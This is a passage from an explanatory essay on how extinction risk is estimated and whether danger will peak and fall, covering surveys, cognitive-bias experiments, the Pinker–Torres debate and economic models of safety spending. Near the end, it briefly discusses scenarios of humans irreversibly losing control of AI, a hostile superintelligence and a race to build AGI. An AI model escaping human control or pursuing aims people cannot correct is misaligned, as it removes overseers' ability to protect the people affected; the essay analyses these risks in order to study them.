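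The organisers then asked again, but first showed respondents examples of unlikely events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and had them answer by filling in *X* in "1 in *X*". The median for extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, and for extinction caused by AI it fell to 1 in 30 million. The experts' estimate of 6% was close to the public's first answer but 900,000 times the second.

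The second answer is almost certainly too low, because Ord's figure for asteroids and comets alone, one in a million per century, is higher. In a later test, the organisers removed the least likely examples, and several respondents picked the lowest number that remained. They seem to have meant "as unlikely as anything you can show me" rather than a specific probability.

The first answer may be no better. People rarely use percentages below 1% in everyday life, so some may say 5% to mean a remote possibility. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%.

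As of the 2024 interview, Karger's team had not tried the second method on experts or superforecasters. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, thought the wording of the questions had probably affected these groups less than the public, since most of the experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. But even if the effect on them were only a hundredth as large as on the public, it would divide their estimates by about 7,500.

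UBC's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* describes a survey of 1,409 Americans in which nearly a third said the world would end within their lifetime. That is far above any estimate in the tournament, but it is not clear how many of them meant extinction. The same research found that people differ over who or what will end the world, and that some look forward to it. A believer who expects God to replace this world with a better one may have no opinion about the risk from engineered viruses.

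### Why the estimates are so far apart

Even plentiful data usually comes from disasters far too small to show how likely extinction is. The blogger titotal uses terrorism as an example in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. Researchers compiled data on more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years and found that the death tolls roughly followed a power law, a pattern in which each tenfold increase in deaths divides the probability by the same factor. Extending this pattern to the whole human population gives a chance of about 3 in a billion that a terrorist attack will cause extinction in the next 50 years.

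titotal advises against taking this number seriously. The data cover death tolls up to the thousands, so we have to extend the line through another seven tenfold increases. Its slope also changed over the 50 years, with an exponent that varied between 1.5 and 3. Moving from the lower value to the higher makes each tenfold increase about 32 times less likely than before. After seven of them, the two forecasts differ by a factor of about 30 billion.

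Estimates also diverge when analysts multiply several uncertain numbers. Suppose an accident requires five things to go wrong, and an analyst could be out by a factor of three in either direction on each. In the worst case, the result is 243 times too high or too low. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, found an even wider gap in a dispute about influenza research. Two sets of scientists estimated the chance that a laboratory accident would start a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, which multiplied the chance that a worker would catch the virus by the chance that safety measures would then fail, but one result was more than ten million times the other.

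Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published estimates for 13 kinds of hazard. They found no single best method for making such estimates, and they complain that researchers often keep quoting badly made ones when better ones exist. They recommend wider use of structured methods for questioning experts, such as the Delphi technique. In this technique, experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers, then revise their own. This can remove careless mistakes, but it can't supply evidence that none of the experts has.

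Modesty can also make people overestimate a risk. titotal imagines asking a friend, Ed, how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. Ed knows little about volcanoes and doesn't want to sound overconfident, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so Ed's answer is about 700 times too high. He has assumed that anything he knows little about has at least a 5% chance of happening.

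If many people in a field start from the same published number, their agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. titotal worries that a prominent researcher's guess of 5% could spread until it became the moderate position, when a first guess of 0.1% would have done so just as easily. The experts in the tournament who relied on Ord's book were not giving fifty judgements independent of his.

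Some disagreements would remain even without these errors. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project involving 22 people with opposing views about AI. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. Karger says that participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the project and came to understand each other's arguments, yet hardly changed their minds. They also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their views closer together. The best one they found would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

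The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The worried group gave a 40% chance of a set of very bad outcomes from AI, which included extinction and the loss of half the population, and the sceptics gave 30%. So the sceptics also saw a danger from AI, but mostly expected it to come later.

### Is extinction likelier to kill you than a car crash?

In 2016 Torres argued that a person is nearly ten times as likely to die in a human extinction event as in a car accident. About one American in 9,395 dies in a car accident each year, which comes to roughly 0.85% over an 80-year life. Torres compares this with the 9.5% chance of extinction per century that follows from the *Stern Review*'s yearly rate of 0.1%. Using 80 years for both lowers the chance of extinction to 7.7%, which is still nine times the risk from cars.

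The weakness is the 0.1%, which the Review assumed in order to discuss how much weight to give future generations. In *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, Sandman (2016) traces how it came to look like a measurement. A report by the Global Priorities Project, a research group, said that the Review had "suggested" a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction, and a highlighted summary in the same report called it an "estimate". *The Atlantic* built an article around the comparison with car crashes. After a critic on Tumblr pointed out the mistake, both the group and the magazine published corrections, though the magazine's gave the wrong number.

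Torres, whose article appeared the following month, knew the figure was an assumption but argued that scholars who have looked at the evidence generally give higher ones. Participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes gave a 19% chance of extinction this century, and Bostrom thought it misguided to put the risk below 25%. The astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation a 50% chance of surviving the century.

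But only the first of these is about extinction. Bostrom's figure covers every existential catastrophe, and Rees's is about civilisation. Because many people might live through either kind of disaster, we can't compare these two figures directly with deaths on the road. The conference figure has the same problem as the one from Harvard, since people who attend a conference on global catastrophes are likely to be worried about them.

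Torres's claim is true if the yearly risk of extinction is above 1 in 9,395, which is about 1.1% per century. The table converts several estimates into an average yearly risk and compares them with the risk from cars.

| Source of the estimate | Yearly chance of extinction | Compared with a fatal car accident |
|---|---|---|
| *Stern Review*'s assumption | 1 in 1,000 | 9 times as likely |
| Tournament experts | 1 in 1,260 | 7 times as likely |
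| Tournament superforecasters | 1 in 7,800 | 1.2 times as likely |
| Ord, natural causes only | 1 in 1 million | 106 times less likely |
| College graduates, second answer | 1 in 1.2 billion | 125,000 times less likely |

Torres is right by the experts' figures, even without the *Stern Review*, and the two risks are nearly equal by the superforecasters' figures. This is striking if either group is even roughly correct. But the risk from cars is calculated from tens of thousands of deaths a year, while the other figure is a judgement about something that has never happened.

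Torres concludes that people fear the wrong things. People certainly do more to protect themselves from car accidents than from extinction, but that doesn't show that they think extinction is unlikely. Sandman, a specialist in risk communication, gives several other reasons why they might do nothing about it. Some find the subject so frightening that they refuse to think about it. Others believe that nobody can prevent such a disaster, or that preventing it is not their job. There is also no obvious precaution against nuclear war comparable to wearing a seat belt.

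Sandman thinks people struggle to keep in mind that something is both terrible and unlikely. The first is a reason to take precautions and the second is a reason not to bother, so they focus on one and forget the other. They usually overreact to possible catastrophes. For example, suppose one hazard kills 50 people a year across a country, and another has a one in ten chance of killing all 5,000 people in a single neighbourhood in the next decade. Both kill 50 people a year on average, but the second will cause far more alarm. Sandman suggests the overreaction stops when a disaster seems too extreme to be credible, and people then treat a very small chance as no chance at all. If so, they might worry too much about a pandemic that would kill millions and too little about one that would kill everybody.

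### Experiments on how people judge danger

Psychologists have found several habits of judgement that could make people underestimate the risk of extinction, but the studies were about hurricanes, small bets and bags of marbles.

One reason people might underestimate the risk is that they tend to find a lucky escape reassuring. In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin (2011) told some participants about earlier storms that could have caused damage but, by luck, had not. These participants were less likely to buy flood insurance than those who weren't told. This was true of both members of the public and people with a particular interest in risk and natural disasters. In a second experiment, participants had to decide whether to evacuate, and near misses again made them less cautious, even though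 the researchers also told them the probability of damage.

A near miss can have the opposite effect if people see how close it came to disaster. In a 2012 follow-up, the same researchers found that participants became more careful when they understood the event as a disaster that almost happened rather than one that was avoided. This resembles the dispute over nuclear close calls. People may feel safer when they hear that the Cuban missile crisis ended peacefully and less safe when they hear about the submarine with the nuclear torpedo, but neither reaction is evidence of how close the submarine came to firing.

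A second habit is to neglect rare events when learning from experience. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Ralph Hertwig and colleagues gave 100 students a series of choices between gambles. One choice was between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Half the students read the odds, and the others had to discover them by sampling each option on a computer as often as they liked before choosing.

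Of the 25 students who read the odds for this problem, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of the 25 who learned from experience. One reason is that those who learned from experience typically sampled only about 15 times across the two options. Someone who tries a gamble seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing a loss that occurs one time in ten. These students were also influenced more by their latest draws than by earlier ones.

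This experiment seems to explain why an unbroken record of survival feels so safe, especially since nobody survives an extinction to learn from it. But people also learn about the end of the world from books, films and news reports, and the students who read a description gave the rare loss much more weight. We can't tell from the experiment which kind of learning matters more for extinction. People may well underestimate the danger if they rely on humanity's long record, but they may overestimate it if they have just read a book about it.

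People also misjudge the chance that at least one of several things will happen. In *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events* (1973), Maya Bar-Hillel let people choose between bets on drawing coloured marbles from a bag, with each marble going back after the draw. The bets included these three:

- drawing one red marble from a bag that is half red, which has a 50% chance
- drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red, which has a 48% chance
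- drawing a red marble at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red, which has a 52% chance

Most people preferred the second bet to the first and the first to the third, so they chose the less likely event both times. They seem to have started from the chance of a single draw, 90% or 10%, and not adjusted it far enough.

Extinction has the same structure as the third bet, since one fatal path is enough. Yudkowsky, in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, therefore argues that people may underestimate the total risk even if they judge each danger correctly. The same mistake can make a safety plan look better than it is. A plan with seven parts that must all work, each 90% reliable, will probably fail.

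However, the correct probabilities in Bar-Hillel's experiment differ by only two percentage points, so the choices show the direction of the error but not its size. Someone who uses the formula for combining paths can also avoid the error, as long as the separate probabilities are right.

Yudkowsky also draws on research into floods. In 1962 the geographer Robert Kates described people on flood plains as "prisoners of their experience", because the worst flood they remembered seemed to limit what they would prepare for. Later researchers found that dams and levees prevented small floods but gave people a false sense of security, so they took fewer precautions. The remaining floods then did so much more damage that the average yearly damage increased. If people treat past disasters as an upper limit in the same way, they will discount extinction, which is worse than anything in recorded history.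 Yudkowsky says only that extinction risks "may tend to be underestimated", and he is right to be cautious.

Other experiments suggest the opposite. Adding details to a story can make it seem more likely, although each detail is another way for it to be wrong. In the early 1980s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was in the coming year. They asked another group about the same break together with a Russian invasion of Poland, and that group gave a significantly higher probability.

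Business students due to travel to Bangkok made a similar mistake with terrorism insurance. On average they would pay $17.19 to cover the flight home, $13.90 to cover both flights and only $7.44 to cover the whole trip, which included both flights. A detailed account of how an engineered virus could wipe out humanity might likewise seem more probable than the plain statement that something will do so.

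Only the experiment with the 912 graduates asked about extinction itself. It showed that the form of the question can change the answer enormously, but it didn't show which answer is closer to the truth. The other experiments studied gambles and storms, which people can observe many times, so applying their results to extinction, which nobody has observed, is extrapolation.

### Pinker's case that the fear is exaggerated

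In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that estimates of existential risk are more likely to be too high than too low. Nobody can rerun history thousands of times and count the disasters, so a stated probability of 0.01 or 0.0001 expresses only the speaker's confidence. Pinker thinks two biases inflate it. Availability bias makes events seem more likely when examples come easily to mind, and films about the end of the world supply plenty. Negativity bias makes people pay more attention to bad possibilities than good ones. People also gain socially from gloom, because they sound serious when they issue warnings and can sound naive when they don't.

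Pinker's main example is the millennium bug. In the 1990s experts feared that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because many programs stored only the last two digits of the year. Organisations spent about $100 billion on repairs. Very little went wrong on the day, even in countries and small businesses that had done nothing to prepare.

Pinker also worries about how constant warnings affect people. In a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, most of those who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that people should concentrate on looking after themselves and those they love. If people react this way, exaggerating the danger could make them less willing to do anything about it.

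One of Torres's replies is that researchers who study existential risk know about these biases and can guard against them. But knowing about a bias does not reliably remove it. In an experiment that Yudkowsky describes, participants judged whether a city had been negligent in failing to foresee a flood. Of those who knew that the flood had happened, 57% found the city negligent. Of those who were also explicitly told not to let this knowledge influence them, 56% did.

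Torres also checked Pinker's evidence that the biases inflate estimates of extreme risks. Pinker cites six pages of one of his earlier books, which according to Torres discuss the statistics of terrorism without mentioning either bias. This is a fair criticism of the citation, but better evidence exists. In a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues, people greatly overestimated the frequency of rare causes of death and underestimated that of common ones. A follow-up found that people overestimated the causes that two newspapers reported most heavily. The correlations between their errors and the coverage were 0.85 and 0.89.

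That research supports Pinker's view of rare dangers in the news, though the participants judged dangers that kill some people every year. It does not show that specialists make the same mistake about extinction. The press may also say little about some of the less familiar ways extinction could happen.

Torres's best reply is that Pinker lists only the biases that exaggerate danger. Other biases, such as overconfidence and the habit of underestimating combined risks, could hide it. Torres also cites observation selection effects, but these probably have little influence on estimates of extinction risk, for the reasons Thomas and Crisford give. Neither Torres nor Pinker has shown which set of biases is stronger, as they would need to do to show that estimates are generally too low or too high.

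Torres is right that a climate scientist's warning has different grounds from a prophecy, and that a failed prophecy is therefore little evidence against the scientist. But Torres also defends high estimates of extinction risk by citing the 19% figure from the 2008 conference, which can't answer Pinker because he doubts figures of that kind.

The tournament provides a little evidence for each side. Participants who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates of every extinction risk, and those most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were. That fits Pinker's suspicion that fear spreads within a group. But everyone underestimated how fast AI would improve, and the less worried group underestimated it more.

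A better test would use rare events whose frequency is known. In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger suggests asking people for the chance that a bee sting, lightning or a falling fridge will kill someone, and comparing ways of putting the question. A team led by Pavel Atanasov had begun such an experiment by 2024, and its first few hundred participants were more accurate with some methods than with others. If the most accurate method also lowered the experts' estimates of extinction, Pinker's case would be much stronger, though people who judge bee stings well could still be poor judges of a danger with no death records.

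## The bottleneck hypothesis: danger peaks and then falls

Most of the forecasts above stop at 2100. According to the bottleneck hypothesis, the danger of extinction will soon fall and stay low. If so, someone who accepts the tournament experts' 6% chance of extinction by 2100 can still expect humanity to last a million years.

### The time of perils

The dangerous period is usually called the "time of perils", a name the astronomer Carl Sagan gave it in *Pale Blue Dot*. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) quotes a passage in which Sagan imagines the same history on many planets. Life evolves, then intelligence, and the intelligent creatures discover laws of nature that they can use to save lives or end them on a vast scale. Some civilisations "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and pass safely through the time of perils, while the others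 perish. Sagan thought humans were in danger because their power had grown faster than their wisdom.

The philosopher Derek Parfit had a similar view. In *On What Matters* (2011), he called the present "the hinge of history" and suggested that if people acted wisely over the next few centuries, humanity would survive its most dangerous period and could then spread through the galaxy.

Ord calls this period the Precipice and dates it from the first atomic bomb test in 1945. He argues that humanity cannot sustain this level of risk for long, because at one in six per century it would have only a 16% chance of lasting ten centuries. The period will therefore probably end within a few centuries, when people either bring the risk under control or destroy themselves. This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't support the bottleneck hypothesis, because the period would also be short if it ended in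 extinction.

### How fast the danger has to fall

The chance of surviving every future century is an endless product, (1 − *r*₁) × (1 − *r*₂) × (1 − *r*₃) and so on. When a rate *r* is small, 1 − *r* is very close to e^(−*r*), and multiplying powers of e means adding their exponents. The chance of surviving forever is therefore roughly

e^(−(*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + …)).

The chance of surviving forever is above zero if the extinction rates add up to a finite number. Extinction is certain sooner or later if their sum grows without limit, however small the individual rates become. Aschenbrenner and Trammell state the same condition for a smooth curve, replacing the sum with the area under the curve, which they call the cumulative risk.

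Three invented futures show how much depends on the speed of the fall. All three start with a 20% risk in the first century.

- In the first, the risk stays at 20% for five centuries and is 0.01% per century from then on.
- In the second, the risk in century *n* is 0.2/*n*, so it goes 20%, 10%, 6.7%, 5% and so on.
- In the third, the risk in century *n* is 0.2/*n*², so it goes 20%, 5%, 2.2%, 1.25% and so on.

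| Chance of surviving | 20%, then 0.01% | 0.2/*n* | 0.2/*n*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 centuries | 33% | 61% | 73% |
| 100 centuries | 32% | 34% | 70% |
| 1,000 centuries | 30% | 22% | 70% |
| 10,000 centuries | 12% | 14% | 70% |
| 1 million centuries | almost 0 | 5% | 70% |

In the middle column, the chance of survival shrinks towards zero, which is surprising because the risk of 0.2/*n* never stops falling and is below 0.01% after century 2,000. The risks between any century and one twice as far away add up to about 0.14, so each doubling of the time survived reduces humanity's remaining chance of survival by about 13%, and the doublings never end. With 0.2/*n*², all the risks together add up to only 0.33, and the chance of survival settles at about 70%.

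The sharp drop in the left-hand column doesn't meet the condition either, because a risk of 0.01% per century adds up to infinity over unlimited time. But in the 33% of cases where humanity gets through the five bad centuries, it has a nine in ten chance of lasting at least another 100,000 years, and it lasts another million on average. That is clearly a bottleneck, so the hypothesis doesn't require a finite sum. The condition matters for the stronger claim that humanity might never destroy itself. Even that claim covers only human-made dangers. Aschenbrenner and Trammell leave natural risk out of their model, so "survival" there means lasting until a natural disaster ends humanity.

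The low rate also has to hold with very few exceptions. If one century in every hundred after the bottleneck returned to the old 20% risk, perhaps because a treaty collapsed, the chance of lasting another 1,000 centuries would fall from 90% to about 10%.

### Why richer societies might buy more safety

Economists have modelled one possible cause of such a fall in detail. A person who can barely afford food may sensibly take a dangerous job for higher pay, but someone who is comfortable gains less from extra money and has more to lose by dying. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the economist Charles Jones, and later Leopold Aschenbrenner, applied this idea to whole societies. In their models, inventors can work on ordinary technology or on safety technology. As people get richer, they "pivot to safety", accepting slower growth in return for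 a better chance of survival.

In *Securing posterity*, an essay published by Works in Progress, Aschenbrenner thinks people now sacrifice more to prevent deaths because they are richer. His evidence is the influenza pandemic of 1918, when American restrictions lasted only about a month on average and were milder than those for COVID-19, although influenza was arguably deadlier and killed younger people. Wealth may well be part of the reason, but in 2020 many people could also work from home, and doctors knew far more about viruses. Both societies were also responding to a disease that was already killing people, whereas preventing extinction requires spending on protection against something that has never happened.

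In the first version of the economic model, from 2019, Aschenbrenner made the danger grow with consumption and shrink with the output of a separate safety sector. He found that humanity could be living through a time of perils, rich enough to destroy itself but not to spend much on safety. Catastrophe could still be unavoidable if the danger grew quickly with the size of the economy and research brought rapidly diminishing returns.

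Philip Trammell then joined as co-author, and the two rebuilt the model. In Aschenbrenner and Trammell's version of December 2024, *A* is the level of technology. It is also the most that people could consume if they took no precautions. They actually consume a share *x* of it, between 0 and 1, and give up the rest for safety. Giving it up can mean paying for things like pandemic detection or refusing to use a profitable but dangerous technology. The hazard rate, *δ*, is

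*δ* = *k* × *A*^α × *x*^β,

where *k*, α and β are positive constants. New technology always makes the world more dangerous if *x* stays the same. In their simulation α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling *A* doubles the hazard. But if people keep their consumption where it was and put all the new capacity into safety, *x* halves and the hazard falls by half. This works only because β is greater than α. If it weren't, people could never lower the hazard without consuming less and less, and the authors simply assume that it is.

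An imaginary planner chooses *x* at every moment to maximize people's total well-being, giving less weight to well-being further in the future. In the simulation the weight falls by 2% a year, so the planner cares little about the distant future. The planner's choice also depends heavily on another constant, γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The amount an extra dollar of consumption adds to well-being is proportional to 1/*C*^γ, where *C* is current consumption. With γ at 1.5, as in the simulation, people who consume four times as much get an eighth of the benefit from each extra dollar.

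While people are poor, the planner sets *x* to 1 and makes no sacrifice for safety, so the hazard rises along with technology. Later the planner starts to give up consumption, and goes on until giving up another 1% would cost as much as the added safety is worth. At that point

*C*^(1−γ) = β × *δ* × *v*,

where *v* is the value that the planner gives to humanity's future. With γ at 1.5, the left side halves whenever consumption quadruples. The value of the future levels off, because beyond a certain point extra wealth adds almost nothing to well-being. The hazard must therefore halve too. Aschenbrenner and Trammell call the resulting rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the environmental Kuznets curve, on which pollution first rises and then falls as a country gets richer.

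Catastrophe is certain, however, if γ is 1 or lower. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard eventually falls only in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is time, much like the 0.2/*n* example, and if γ is below 1, the hazard levels off above zero. Aschenbrenner and Trammell take 1.5 as a central estimate from the economics literature. But such estimates come from people with ordinary incomes, and the model extends them to people many times richer than anyone studied.

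The simulation starts in 1949 and sets today's hazard at 0.1% a year, to match the *Stern Review*'s assumption. With technology growing by 2% a year, the hazard peaks around 2049 at about 0.18% a year, and the chance of surviving from now on is about 65%. Some of the numbers were chosen to make the curve easy to see, so the date of the peak is not a forecast.

The hazard falls slowly. In the long run it shrinks by 0.4% a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve and reaches 0.01% per century some 1,800 years after the peak. By 2249, according to the formula, people would consume less than a tenth of what they could and give up the rest for safety, though they would still consume seven or eight times as much as today. The planner in the simulation would choose this, but nothing in history shows that people would agree to it.

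### When faster growth lowers the total risk

Aschenbrenner and Trammell also conclude that faster technological progress can make humanity safer, which many people find odd. In the simplest version of the argument, the hazard depends only on the level of technology, not on policy. Suppose a certain stage of technology carries a hazard of 0.1% a year. If humanity takes twenty years to pass through it, the risk is about 2%, and if it takes ten years, about 1%. Faster progress may raise the risk in the near future by bringing a more dangerous stage forward, but it also shortens the time spent in each stage.

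If the cumulative risk is finite, a lasting acceleration therefore reduces it. If it is infinite, a temporary acceleration makes no difference, since catastrophe was certain anyway. Permanent stagnation eventually leads to catastrophe, because the hazard stays above zero forever. If a shock returned the world to its condition in 1924, the hazard might be much lower for a while, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. If such shocks kept recurring, one of those standoffs would presumably end in disaster.

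Good policy strengthens the effect. Growth makes people richer sooner, so they start paying for safety sooner, and expecting a better future gives them more reason to protect it. Still, the benefit can be modest. In the simulation, jumping ten years ahead raises the 65% chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points.

The argument assumes that everything affecting the hazard speeds up together. Aschenbrenner and Trammell give an example in which it doesn't. Safety measures improve on a fixed timetable and cut the hazard in proportion to 1/(1 + *t*)², while technology pushes it up. If technology grows like √(1 + *t*), the hazard falls fast enough for survival to be possible. If technology speeds up and grows like (1 + *t*)^1.5, the hazard falls only like 1/√(1 + *t*), and catastrophe becomes certain. They accept that speeding up vaccines while holding back the tools for engineering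 diseases may well be safer than speeding up or slowing down all research.

The danger may also come from developing new technologies, as in Bostrom's urn, rather than from living with them once they exist. Aschenbrenner and Trammell call the first transition risk and the second state risk. If each experiment carries a fixed risk, doing the same experiments sooner leaves the total risk unchanged. If hurried experiments are more dangerous, faster progress can increase the total. For example, if doubling the pace of progress makes each year four times as dangerous, humanity reaches the same technology in half as many years but at twice the total risk.

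A policy response could reverse this. In their model of transition risk, with β and γ as in the simulation, a planner already paying for safety would respond to such a brief doubling of pace with enough extra precautions to cut the risk during that period by about a third. They warn that this exaggerates the benefit, because the model assumes that one precaution can protect against many experiments at once. Testing sewage for new diseases works like that, but protective equipment does not, since every laboratory needs its own.

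In the newest version, from December 2025, Aschenbrenner and Trammell find that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth brings both higher consumption and a better chance of survival. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog's commentary on the paper, concludes that caution should never mean slowing down. That goes beyond the model, in which growth lowers risk largely because it brings strict regulation sooner. Aschenbrenner and Trammell say in the 2024 version that they are not arguing against regulating dangerous technologies.

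### Objections to the economic model

Thorstad calls the 2019 draft probably the best argument for a time of perils but objects that it wrongly attributes the risk to consumption. Consuming more does worsen climate change when it means burning more fuel. But people who think existential risk is high mostly fear engineered diseases and artificial intelligence, and those dangers come from technological progress. People could learn to build a deadlier virus even if they consumed less.

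Thorstad also doubts that a society can always make itself safer by moving workers and researchers into safety work. More workers with today's tools could not stop a large asteroid, for example. Someone would have to invent a way to deflect it, and Ord and others fear that people might use the same invention to steer an asteroid towards the Earth.

Aschenbrenner and Trammell reply in a footnote that Thorstad was criticising an earlier draft and that the current model is robust to the criticism. They are largely right about the first objection. In the revised formula, new technology itself raises the hazard if people keep consuming the same share of what they could, but the hazard can still fall because people choose to consume a smaller share as they get richer. The second objection, however, now applies to the assumption that β is greater than α. If safety technologies keep creating new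 dangers, extra capacity might not reduce the hazard by enough, and they offer no evidence that it always would.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that the world has no planner. Safety is a global public good, which every country benefits from whoever pays, so each government would prefer to leave the cost to others. Suppose the world consisted of twenty equal countries, each counting only its own twentieth of the benefit from its precautions. A rough calculation with the simulation's numbers suggests that they would start paying for safety about a century later than the planner would, when the hazard was already well over 1% a year. The hazard would still fall eventually, but the chance of survival would drop from 65% to a few per cent.

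Some evidence suggests that the world spends too little on reducing existential risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk can be justified in most of the scenarios considered, even for someone who gives no weight to future generations. Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risks of every kind, or roughly a ten-thousandth of 1% of its output. Aschenbrenner and Trammell think this figure greatly understates the real effort because it leaves out the cost of regulation and the money people spend on safety for other reasons. But they accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could overturn their result.

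Rivalry is a further problem, because fear of an enemy may have little to do with wealth. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the 2019 draft, a commenter called Carl pointed out that a country afraid of conquest may pay for dangerous weapons however much its citizens already consume. Companies can be in a similar position. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people across most tasks. In their model, when each firm has more resources, AGI is always expected to arrive sooner, but the risk of doom rises in some conditions and falls in others. Greater wealth makes safety easier to afford, but rivals also have to find a way to stop sacrificing safety to compete.

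### Settling other worlds

Sagan thought that every civilisation must settle other worlds to survive. Thorstad reports that the astronomer Ćirković considers settlement the only viable way for humanity to last, and that Elon Musk has given survival as a reason for going to Mars.

Settling other worlds could make the risk of extinction fall fast enough for humanity to survive for a very long time. Suppose humans occupy one world in the first century, two in the second, three in the third and so on, and each world has a 20% chance per century of losing its whole population. If these disasters are independent and survivors always resettle the empty worlds, humanity dies out only if every world fails in the same century. The chance of that is 20% in the first century, 4% in the second and 0.8% in the third. The rates for all centuries add up to 25%, and the chance of surviving forever is about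 76%.

Settling other worlds protects humanity only if disasters strike each world independently. An asteroid that hits Earth will not hit Mars, but a hostile superintelligence or a deliberately spread disease might reach both. If one such danger had a 1% chance per century of striking every world at once, humanity's chance of lasting 100 centuries would fall to 28%, and adding more worlds would not help.

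Thorstad therefore thinks settlement would protect people mainly from natural disasters, which are a tiny part of the total risk on Ord's figures. Thorstad says it is hard to imagine a machine that controls all life on Earth but cannot defeat a few colonists on Mars. Settling other stars would give better protection, because if nothing travels faster than light, settlers many light years away might have years to prepare for a danger from elsewhere. But humans probably won't live that far apart until many thousands of years from now, so settlement could not end the dangerous period soon. Some writers also think settlement would create new dangers, such as wars between worlds.

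### Wiser people and stronger institutions

Sagan hoped that humanity would grow wiser, and Ord has developed the idea. Ord compares humanity to a child and suggests that humanity as a whole could acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity even if individual people stayed much the same. Thorstad replies that neither writer explains why this should happen soon or how it would cut the risk by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

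A government that cares only about its own citizens, who make up 5% of humanity, ignores 95% of the harm that a global catastrophe would do. Thorstad points out that uniting all countries would make prevention at most 20 times as important to such a government. (The factor would be larger for small countries such as Britain, which has less than 1% of the world's people.) This is a fair limit on how much more a world government would care, but it leaves out the effect of ending arms races between states, which could remove some dangers almost entirely.

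Making governments more patient runs into the same difficulty. Some countries have appointed commissioners to speak for future generations or held citizens' assemblies about long-term problems. Thorstad agrees that such reforms can help, for example with climate policy, but doubts that voters would accept a government much more patient than they are.

An institution strong enough to control dangerous technology everywhere could itself cause a catastrophe. If a tyranny took over a world government, no outside power could remove it. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* introduces the term "lock-in escape velocity" for how a short period of entrenched power can become a much longer one. Leaders who were secure for twenty years might, for example, use the time to develop surveillance that kept them secure for another hundred. Humanity might then avoid extinction and still permanently lose most of its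 potential.

A weaker institution might not last. The United Nations is 81 years old, while the bottleneck hypothesis requires protection for thousands of years or more. Even occasional breakdowns could undo most of the benefit, as in the example of one bad century in a hundred.

### A well-disposed superintelligence

An artificial superintelligence that wanted to protect people might succeed where human institutions fail. It could watch for dangerous research more closely than any police force, foresee more of the consequences of new inventions, and keep the same aims far longer than a government does. In a 2014 book, Bostrom discussed how such a system might put civilisation under the control of a single agent able to manage existential risks.

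Thorstad sets this possibility aside in the paper as too difficult to discuss briefly. In a summary for an online forum, Thorstad says only that the arguments that don't rely on artificial intelligence are too weak. The case against a time of perils therefore doesn't address artificial intelligence, the cause that some defenders of the hypothesis would put first.

This way out of the bottleneck requires taking what Ord considers the period's greatest risk. The system would need to have good aims from the start, or acquire them while people could still correct it, and then keep them. Rival systems with different aims could recreate the problem of competing states.

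Whether people should hurry to build such a system depends on what they would do with extra time. Suppose all other dangers together carry a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year, and building a superintelligence today would carry a one-time 10% risk but end every other danger if it went well. If a delay would let researchers cut the 10% to 5%, it would be worth waiting up to about 54 years. If they would learn nothing in that time, any delay would only add risk.

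Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies this distinction to a company building ever stronger models. Slowing down means living longer with the current model, but each step to a stronger one stays just as dangerous unless safety research reduces the danger. Gan's scenario takes its figures from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In this scenario, developing at full speed leads to a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control. The company could instead spend some months on safety research alone, then follow the original path and put any computing power it could spare from its growing supply into more safety research. This would lower the risk to 8% with a delay of no more than a year. But that result requires safety research to reach a minimum productivity, and Gan notes that nobody has measured how productive it is.

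### The end of risky invention

If all the danger came from new discoveries, it would end when people stopped making dangerous ones. They might run out of dangerous discoveries to make, because Bostrom's urn may contain only so many black balls, or they might decide to stop. In Jones's models, a society eventually chooses to halt technological development if the value of extra wealth falls quickly enough as people get richer, because further growth isn't worth the risk.

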